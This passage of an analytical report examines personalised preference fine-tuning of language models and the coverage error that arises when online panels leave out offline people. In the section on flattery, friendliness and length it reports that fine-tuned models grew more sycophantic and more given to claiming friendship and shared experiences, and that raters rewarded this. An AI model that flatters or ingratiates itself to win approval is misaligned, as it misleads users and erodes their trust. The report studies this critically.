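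Participants also said which answer felt most personalised, and they usually chose the one they liked best. Overall, the pooled model, which had no information about them, seemed more personalised than the model that had their details in its prompt.

Prompting did poorly overall, but the results differed between the two descriptions. Models given only demographic details had an average rating of 52, and those also given the summary averaged 59. The personalised model averaged 65, so the original Llama must have averaged about 59 as well. Models given the summary therefore did about as well as the original, and those given only demographic details account for most of the poor result. The researchers describe the differences between their four prompting conditions as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a seven-point gap. The gap does fit the earlier evidence that demographics are weak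 predictors of an individual's preferences.

### Flattery, friendliness and length

Fine-tuned models also wrote more. Their first answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the original Llama and 262 for the models with descriptions. An extra 100 characters went with 1.57 times the odds of being the favourite. If length has that effect by itself, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters would multiply their odds by

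$$1.57^{0.49} \approx 1.25$$

The actual figures were 1.31 for the pooled model and 1.46 for the personalised one. By the same calculation, shorter answers would reduce the odds for the models with descriptions to 0.82, and the actual figure was 0.80. Length could explain most of the benefit of pooled training and nearly all of the harm from descriptions. The researchers' own adjusted analysis is consistent with this, although the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the original.

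Answer length complicates the finding that personalisation added little. The two fine-tuned models wrote answers of similar length, so length does not explain the gap between them. When the effect of length is removed, the total benefit is smaller and personalisation accounts for a larger share of it.

The researchers then had GPT-5.4 score the models' behaviour on scales from 1 to 10. Fine-tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and unwarranted agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (which includes acting like a friend and claiming shared experiences) by 0.63 points, and specificity by 0.46 points. With length held constant, people's ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional point of specificity, 2.3 points higher for sycophancy and 1.1 points higher for relationship-seeking.

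Multiplying each change by its reward gives about 2.2 rating points from specificity and 1.8 from flattery and friendliness together. These are associations, and a model did the scoring, but they suggest that people liked the fine-tuned models partly because the answers were more useful and partly because the models were more ingratiating.

A preference dataset can't easily separate flattery from usefulness, because people click on flattering answers and useful ones in the same way. In the conversations, when a model flattered more in one turn, the user tended to flatter more in the next. The user's flattery had a stronger effect on the model's than the model's had on the user's.

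The researchers cite other work in which flattering models made people behave less prosocially and repeated contact with friendly ones led to emotional attachment. A single session of about 52 minutes can't test for either. The analysis also pooled the two fine-tuned models, so it does not show whether personalisation makes flattery worse. That is a reasonable worry, because a model that learned to give three users empty summaries could also learn which users respond best to praise.

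### Why personalisation added so little

One explanation is that PRISM has too few judgements per person. Each participant made about 18 comparisons, and only the five or so on opening messages were between different models. After the opening message, each conversation continued with one model, which offered two answers at each turn, and such pairs often differ too little to reveal a person's values. However, LoRe appeared to need fewer than four comparisons. Either PRISM holds enough information about individuals and P-DPO failed to use it in generating answers, or LoRe's gains would shrink in conversations with real people. Running LoRe's reward model on the choices in PRISM-X would help to decide between these two possibilities.

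Model size may also matter, since a larger model might be able to vary its answers more from one user to the next. The researchers fine-tuned only the 8-billion-parameter version and used the 70-billion version only for prompting, so the experiment did not test this explanation.

Participants' preferences could have changed over the two years, during which the share who used language models daily rose from 5 to 32 per cent. But 92 per cent agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how a model should behave still reflected their preferences. This makes a change less likely, although such statements had been only a weak guide to people's choices.

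The simplest explanation is that the participants mostly wanted the same things, such as longer and more specific answers, and that pooled training taught models to provide them. The country reward models fit this explanation, because they did badly when they learned only from disagreements. P-DPO's results fit it too, since the method reached 91 per cent with invented users of opposite tastes but had a much smaller advantage with real people. Pooled training may also have picked up some individual tastes through the questions, if people returned to subjects they had discussed before.

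This is the best-supported explanation, but only for people like these participants, who all belonged to one online panel, spoke fluent English and chose to return. The pooled model was also trained on their ratings, along with everyone else's, so its success does not show how well it would serve people outside the panel.

A small average gain can also come from a minority who benefit a great deal. The average is 1.5 points whether everyone gains 1.5 points or 15 per cent of people gain 10 and the rest gain nothing. In the second case, personalisation would matter most to the people whom pooled training serves worst. The researchers could check whether the people whose choices in 2023 were hardest to predict from everyone else's gained the most from having their own version.

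### What developers have documented

Commercial assistants mainly personalise through the prompt. PRISM-X describes two common methods, citing documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Users can write custom instructions, or a memory system can retrieve and summarise earlier conversations and add the result to the prompt. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Participants in PRISM-X found active methods of personalisation, such as rating answers or stating preferences, more acceptable than passive ones, which infer preferences from data such as demographics or psychological traits. The average scores were 74 and 53 on a scale from 0 to 100. Participants considered chat history useful but felt that it gave them less control. By these scores, custom instructions and the ratings that P-DPO learns from are more acceptable bases for personalisation than automatic memory.

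The studies of these fine-tuning methods do not document a deployed assistant trained on PRISM, Community Alignment or PLURAL, or one that stores a learned embedding for each user. Companies could be doing either without announcing it, since Chalkidis's audit found that they disclose little about their preference data. Meta has an interest in the subject, since its researchers worked on both Community Alignment and LoRe, but this does not show that its products use the results.

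PRISM-X is also a poor guide to how well prompting works in commercial products, because the researchers used small open models and did not optimise their prompts. They expect prompting to do better with the most capable models. Nobody has yet published a blind comparison of a leading assistant's memory system with a fine-tuned version of the same model, judged by the people whose preferences it learned.

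## People whom online panels do not reach

The evidence on pooled and personalised fine-tuning comes from people who had signed up with a panel company and could spend an hour on a study. The existing datasets can't show whether people who have never signed up with a panel or spent an hour on a study want much the same from a model or something quite different.

Many of the people online panels miss are under-connected, meaning that they have no internet access, or access too poor or expensive for them to join online studies. Others have good connections but live in a country where the panel has few members, or don't speak the language of the study. Better phone networks would help only the under-connected.

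### Two billion people offline

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, publishes the standard estimates of internet use. It estimates that 2 billion people, about a quarter of the world's population, are offline (ITU, 2026). The regional figures below come from the previous year's edition, *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (ITU, 2025).

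| Group | Share offline | Year |
|---|---|---|
| World | 24% | 2026 |
| Men | 21% | 2026 |
| Women | 26% | 2026 |
| Urban residents | 18% | 2026 |
| Rural residents | 37% | 2026 |
| High-income countries | 7% | 2026 |
| Low-income countries | 68% | 2026 |
| Africa | 64% | 2025 |
| Arab States | 30% | 2025 |
| Asia-Pacific | 23% | 2025 |
| Americas, Europe, and the Commonwealth of Independent States | 7–12% | 2025 |

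ITU revises its past estimates as better data arrive, so comparing figures from different editions gives a misleading picture of growth. ITU put internet use in low-income countries at 23 per cent in the 2025 edition and 32 per cent in the 2026 edition, but some of that rise may be due to revision. The figure for Africa may also have changed.

ITU counts people as online if they have used the internet in the past three months, on any device. Taking part in PRISM required much more access than that, because the study took 70 minutes on average and didn't work on a phone. The number of people too poorly connected to take part in a study like this is therefore larger than the 2 billion who are offline, though nobody has counted them for this purpose.

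### What keeps people out

Lack of network coverage is now one of the smaller obstacles to getting online. ITU estimates that 97 per cent of people live within reach of at least a 3G signal. Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* reports that mobile broadband covers 92 per cent of the continent's population, but only 28 per cent use mobile internet on a device of their own. Nearly nine in ten of those who don't therefore live where there is a signal. These figures come from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, which has an interest in showing that its members have extended coverage, but ITU also estimates that few people lack a signal.

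Cost keeps many of these people offline. In the least developed countries, the median price of a basic mobile data plan is 6.1 per cent of average income, about three times the international target of 2 per cent. The GSMA also blames the price of handsets and a lack of digital skills. *报告称非洲数字化进程有进展 互联网使用鸿沟仍突出* (Wang and Wang, 2026) adds a shortage of local content and services, citing the same GSMA report.

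In low-income countries, 57 per cent of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind, compared with more than 95 per cent in high-income countries. Many people share a phone. A woman who borrows her husband's may be able to send a message, but she can't easily spend an hour on a study or answer in private.

People with a good phone and free data can still face other barriers. Someone who can't read can't compare two written answers. PRISM admitted only fluent English speakers, and Community Alignment's annotators had to explain their choices in English. A blind person may be unable to use a page that shows four answers side by side with a slider under each. The same person often faces several of these barriers, so removing one may bring in few new people.

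In PLURAL's human evaluation, Agarwal and colleagues could not test their Malaysian and Zimbabwean models because Prolific had too few participants in either country. The shortage is unsurprising in Zimbabwe, where internet access is poor, but almost all Malaysians are online. Few of them belonged to Prolific, and another panel company or a Malaysian university could probably have found enough evaluators within weeks.

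The training data came from a separate survey and was not affected, but only a language model evaluated how well the Malaysian and Zimbabwean models represented those countries. In Brazil, human evaluators did not clearly confirm the improvement the automated test found, and the Zimbabwean result could be equally uncertain.

### How large the error can be

Coverage error is the error that arises because part of a population had no chance of being asked. It differs from non-response, which occurs when people are asked and decline. Let $c$ be the share of the population that a study can reach, $\mu_R$ the proportion of reached people who favour an answer, and $\mu_U$ the proportion of unreached people who do. The true figure for the population is

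$$\mu = c\,\mu_R + (1-c)\,\mu_U$$

A study that questioned every reachable person would still find only $\mu_R$. Its error would be

$$\mu_R - \mu = \mu_R - c\,\mu_R - (1-c)\,\mu_U = (1-c)(\mu_R - \mu_U)$$

which is the unreached share multiplied by the difference between reached and unreached people.

Suppose that a study can reach 60 per cent of a country's people. Of these, 40 per cent favour an answer, compared with 70 per cent of the rest. The study's estimate is 40 per cent, but the truth is

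$$0.6 \times 40 + 0.4 \times 70 = 52\%$$

The estimate is 12 points too low, and it turns a narrow majority into a minority.

Adding online respondents reduces the margin of error from about 10 points with 100 people to about 1 point with 10,000, but the estimate still centres on 40 per cent. In this example, an unlimited number of online respondents gives an estimate about as far from the truth as a random sample of 17 people from the whole country typically would.

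Training can enlarge the error further. A reward model fitted to the online choices scores this answer 0.41 points below the other answer, when it should score it 0.08 points above. If the starting model gave both answers equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that exactly solved the RLHF objective would give this answer less than 2 per cent of the time. With the correct reward gap, it would do so 69 per cent of the time.

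A small number of offline interviews would remove most of this error. If the researchers questioned 1,000 people online and 100 randomly chosen people from the unreached group, then weighted the two results by the groups' sizes, the estimate would centre on 52 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. Even if each offline interview cost 20 times as much as an online one, the 100 offline interviews would be a better use of the money than 2,000 more online respondents.

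Weighting can repair coverage error only when reached and unreached people with the same recorded traits want the same things. In the example, suppose that 80 per cent of rural people and 30 per cent of urban people favour the answer, whether or not they are online. Rural people are 20 per cent of the reached group and 80 per cent of the unreached, which makes them 44 per cent of the country. Weighting the online sample to match gives

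$$0.44 \times 80 + 0.56 \times 30 = 52\%$$

which is correct. But suppose instead that the answer appeals to people because they are offline, perhaps because it doesn't send them to a website. Rural people who are online would then answer like everyone else who is online, and the weighted estimate would stay at 40 per cent. Online data alone can't show whether rural people who are offline resemble those who are connected.

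World Bank researchers Ambel, McGee and Tsegay reported in 2021 that weighting phone surveys in Ethiopia, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda reduced the bias towards better-off households but didn't remove it. They could check this because interviewers had previously visited the same households.

Coverage error depends on how much the people a panel does not reach differ from those it does. If $\mu_R = \mu_U$, there is no coverage error, even if the study misses most of the country. PRISM-X's participants mostly wanted similar things, such as longer and more specific answers, and people without internet access may want them too. Differences seem more likely where an answer assumes resources that a person lacks, such as a bank account or a nearby clinic. In Community Alignment, reward models predicted the choices of less educated annotators poorly, which hints at a difference, though the way those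 annotators joined may explain it.

### Visiting people and phoning them

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, call finding more representative samples "a relatively straightforward problem to solve" compared with deciding what models should be aligned to. Survey organisations have recruited representative samples for decades, at considerable expense, but collecting judgements of a model's answers is a different task from asking about politics or household income.

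Afrobarometer, a network that surveys public opinion across Africa, interviews people face to face. Its researchers randomly select small areas throughout a country, then households in each area, then one adult in each household. That person chooses the language of the interview. The surveys typically cover 1,200 or 2,400 people per country. The method also reaches people who have no phone or cannot read.

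An interviewer could collect preferences in the same way, using a tablet loaded with prompts and recorded answers in the local language. The tablet would not need a connection during the interview. Because the answers would be prepared in advance, respondents could ask the model their own questions only if the interviewer wrote them down and came back with answers. None of PRISM, Community Alignment and PLURAL collected judgements of model answers this way. PLURAL's underlying survey used face-to-face interviews in most countries, but only to ask about values.

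An interviewer's presence can also influence answers. Using survey data from 14 African countries, Adida, Ferree, Posner and Robinson found in 2016 that people gave systematically different answers to interviewers from their own ethnic group. Similar effects could distort preferences about a model. A respondent might choose the more traditional answer in front of an older man and the more modern one in front of a student from the capital. Letting people listen through headphones and press a button to answer would reduce this pressure.

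Phone calls are cheaper than visits and can reach many people who don't use the internet. In South Sudan, World Bank researchers interviewed people face to face, gave them phones and solar chargers, and then called them every month, so the survey wasn't limited to people who already owned phones. The survey covered living conditions in towns. It shows that repeated calls are possible in a very poor country, but not how well they would work in remote villages.

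Comparing model answers by phone would be slow. The model answers in PRISM averaged 89 words. Reading four aloud at 150 words a minute would take almost two and a half minutes, and listeners would have to remember the first while they heard the fourth. A 15-minute call might have room for five sets of four or about ten pairs. Pairs would be easier to remember, and shorter answers would help. However, people may want different things from a spoken answer than from a written one.

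Callers could also say in their own words what they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the instructions that PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote for an ideal model. These averaged 40 words, which would take about 15 seconds to speak. In such statements, people can express wishes that no candidate response reflects and set conditions, such as wanting something only on request.

Turning the statements into data is harder. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the instructions by the values each one mentioned agreed only moderately (kappa 0.49). Recordings in a language with poor speech recognition would add transcription errors. People also use the same word for different things. Truthfulness, requested by 49 per cent of participants, was the only value that more than a quarter asked for, but some meant that a model should cite sources, some that it should rely on experts, and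 some that it should give unpopular views.

The Global AI Dialogues, a study of what people in several countries want from AI, found a similar ambiguity. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible, but Nigerians took this to mean good output, while Japanese and Germans took it to mean personalisation. A Nigerian who can't afford mobile data might have mentioned the price first, so whether this finding represents Nigeria depends on how the organisers recruited participants. Nationality alone doesn't show whether any of them had limited internet access.

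### Working through local groups

A company from abroad may struggle to gain people's trust, especially if outsiders have previously collected data and given nothing back. Community organisations may already have that trust. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, invited speakers of Māori to record themselves reading sentences and collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days. It kept control of the recordings and used them to build speech recognition.

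This was speech data, where the main aim is to cover many voices and accents. For preference data, it matters more who within the community takes part, and recruiting through broadcasters and local groups would produce a diverse sample but not a representative one. People who respond to a broadcaster's appeal probably care more about the language than others do. A church, a farmers' cooperative and a women's group in the same district would each recruit different people, and their leaders might encourage some members to join and others to stay away.

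Paying local workers gives researchers more control over who takes part. Karya, an Indian organisation that grew out of Microsoft Research India, pays people on low incomes to record and label speech in Indian languages. Its phone app stores tasks and recordings, so workers need an internet connection only occasionally. Project Vaani, run by the Indian Institute of Science with support from Google, aims to collect speech from every district in India. It asks people to describe pictures rather than read a text.

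These projects collected speech, but the same phones could play two answers and record which one the listener prefers. Guo and colleagues relied on native speakers, and Community Alignment made a separate effort to recruit less educated annotators, but both used people who could already work online. Neither tested whether local workers would bring in people who can't.

Researchers would reach more people if they sent interviewers to visit respondents. A local worker with a smartphone could interview neighbours who don't have one. But interviewers who choose their own respondents tend to pick people who are nearby and friendly, so the researchers would still need to select the households.

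### Making a few answers go further

Offline studies will probably get only a few judgements from each person, so methods that learn from little data would suit them. LoRe adapted to new users in PRISM from fewer than four comparisons each, and the 10 to 20 questions that Shenfeld and colleagues needed would fit into one or two phone calls.

However, LoRe can only build a newcomer's reward by mixing base rewards learned from earlier users. Suppose some people dislike being told to look something up online because they have no internet access. If everyone in the original data has broadband, the data won't show that dislike, and training won't produce a base reward for it. The system will then model an offline person's preferences as a mixture of online people's preferences, however many comparisons that person makes. Researchers would need to include unreached people when learning the base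 rewards, not only when fitting the weights.

Survey statisticians face a related problem when they estimate opinion in small groups. They often combine a group's own answers with the average for everyone else:

$$\hat\mu_g = \frac{n}{n+k}\,\bar{y}_g + \frac{k}{n+k}\,\bar{y}$$

Here $\bar{y}_g$ is the average among the group's $n$ respondents, $\bar{y}$ is the general average, and $k$ is the weight given to the general average, expressed as a number of respondents. Statisticians use a large $k$ when groups usually differ little. If $k = 10$, 70 per cent of offline respondents favour an answer, and the online average is 40 per cent, then the estimate for offline people is 55 per cent with ten offline respondents and 67 per cent with 100.

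The method makes estimates from small samples less erratic, which is valuable when ten people's answers could easily mislead. But it pulls the estimate for the least-studied group towards those for the people researchers already know most about. It works best when several poorly reached groups provide the comparison, so that $k$ reflects how much such groups really differ.

Another source of sparse feedback is behaviour, such as which model a user talks to first or how long they stay. It requires no extra effort from users, but it is a poor substitute for asking them. *PRISM-X* reports that behaviour and explicit judgements identified the same favourite among four models only 30 to 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Ratings and the prices people offered agreed 72 per cent of the time. Where internet access is expensive, a short conversation may only mean that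 the user ran out of credit.

### Simulated respondents

If people are hard to reach, a developer might ask a language model to answer for them. PRISM-X compared such simulated respondents with real ones. GPT-4o played each participant in the same experiment, based on their demographic details, their description of their own values, and their instructions for an ideal model.

In one version, GPT-4o read the participant's conversations with the four models and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the instructions for each type of conversation, talked to the models itself and ranked them. The researchers compared both versions with the rankings that 497 people gave in 1,855 trials.

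To measure agreement, they used Kendall's $\tau$. Four models make six pairs, and for each trial

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{6}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the simulated and real rankings put in the same order and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and random ones average 0. As a benchmark, the researchers compared each person's ranking with the ratings that the same person gave in the same trial.

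| | Real conversations | Own conversations | Person's own ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average $\tau$ | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Share of pairs in the same order | 61% | 56% | 79% |
| Picked the person's favourite | 40% | 32% | 69% |

Over all trials, the simulations' scores for the four models correlated with people's scores at 0.99 and 0.98. GPT-4o's own conversations produced the same ranking as people did, but its judgements of the real conversations swapped the two fine-tuned models. The correlations are weaker evidence than they look because they rest on only four models, and because people and GPT-4o both prefer long answers. A simulation that reflected little else about people could have got most of the order right.

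The simulations were not much better than guessing at predicting one person's preferences. The benchmark may exaggerate their shortfall, since people gave the ratings and the ranking within minutes of each other, and their answers might be less consistent a month apart. Still, a correct overall ranking is not enough for a developer who wants to know what a particular group or person prefers.

The simulated users also raised different topics from the real ones, were far more alike, and were more influenced by where an answer appeared on the screen. Real people were somewhat more likely to favour a model that acted like a friend, but the simulated users who held their own conversations were not. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may imitate people better, but that would need testing against real participants.

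Simulating unreached people would be harder still. PRISM's participants had described their values in writing, and GPT-4o could draw on those descriptions. For an offline farmer in Zimbabwe, a developer might have only a census category, and the model would have to fill in the rest from text written mostly by people with internet access. In the coverage example, if the simulation put support for the answer among unreached people at 45 per cent instead of the true 70, the national estimate would rise only from 40 to 42 per cent, and the developer could discover the mistake only by asking some of those people.

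Simulated respondents do have a more limited use in testing a questionnaire or recruitment plan before interviews begin, when a wrong guess about someone's preferences does little harm.

### Consent, privacy and pay

The participants in PRISM-X agreed to take part and to have their new answers linked to those from 2023. They had used chat models before and could imagine what the researchers would do with the data. Someone who has never seen a chat model can't give informed consent just by reading a paragraph about "training". An interviewer could first demonstrate a model, then explain aloud that a company may use the person's choices to change how the model answers other people, and record the person's agreement.

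People should also know that withdrawing their data has limits. A researcher can delete someone's entry from a dataset, but this does not remove copies that may already be in circulation or change models already trained on the entry. Researchers can make withdrawal more effective by waiting a few weeks before they release the data.

The details that make these datasets useful can also identify people. A village of a few hundred people may have only one widow in her sixties who finished secondary school. Her neighbours could recognise her from those details and read any views she gave on religion or the government. Voice recordings increase the risk. Publishing age bands and regions instead of exact ages and villages would protect her, but would make small groups harder to study. Researchers could also keep the detailed version private and let others run analyses on it without downloading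 it.

Pay is another difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues paid their evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan $8 an hour, and PRISM-X paid everyone £12. A flat rate treats equal work equally, but in a poor district it may be so far above local wages that people feel unable to refuse, or that relatives compete for places. Community Alignment adjusted pay to each country and to annotators' education, which avoids this problem but means that a company pays poorer people less for the same judgement.

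The case for the flat rate is stronger when the task is short and harmless, because an hour's unusually good pay is unlikely to make anyone accept a serious risk. Each person's judgement is also worth as much to the company as anyone else's. For repeated work, researchers could ask local organisations what rate would cause resentment. For both kinds of work, they should cover the cost of mobile data and calls, and pay people whether or not their choices agree with other people's.

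### Judging models one does not use

Even a well-paid and fully informed participant may get nothing from the finished model. Critics could object that companies would be collecting data from poor people to improve a product for richer ones. They could also argue that people who have never used chat models are badly placed to judge them, and that these people's time would be better spent on other things.

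One reply is that models affect people who never use them. A clinic may use one to draft advice, or an official may use one to summarise applications, and the patient and the applicant have an interest in how it handles their cases. This is a good reason to ask them about the rules a model should follow, such as whether it may advise a clinic to turn someone away, but a weaker reason to have them rate chat answers on topics such as holiday plans.

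Another reply is that many people who are offline today will soon be online. ITU estimates that the number of people online rose by about 200 million in the past year. If developers ask people what they want only after they come online, the newcomers will get models fitted to everyone else. This reply applies to people who are likely to get access soon, but much less to those who will remain offline for decades.

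Inexperience with language models seems manageable. Among the people who returned for PRISM-X, 19 per cent had never used a language model when they joined PRISM in 2023. They rated answers alongside everyone else, and two years later only 2 per cent of the returning group were still non-users. However, these beginners were all comfortable enough online to join a panel, and many under-connected people would not be. A sensible precaution would be to give offline participants some time with a model before they judge it.

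Neither reply addresses the complaint about who profits. Some data projects have tried to share the gains. Karya says it pays workers again when it resells their data. Te Hiku Media licenses its recordings on the condition that their use benefits Māori. A developer could agree to test its model in the participants' language, offer it over ordinary phone calls, or fund a local organisation to keep the data and decide who may use them. Such terms would cost more than a one-off payment, but they would give people a reason to take part even if they don't own a smartphone.
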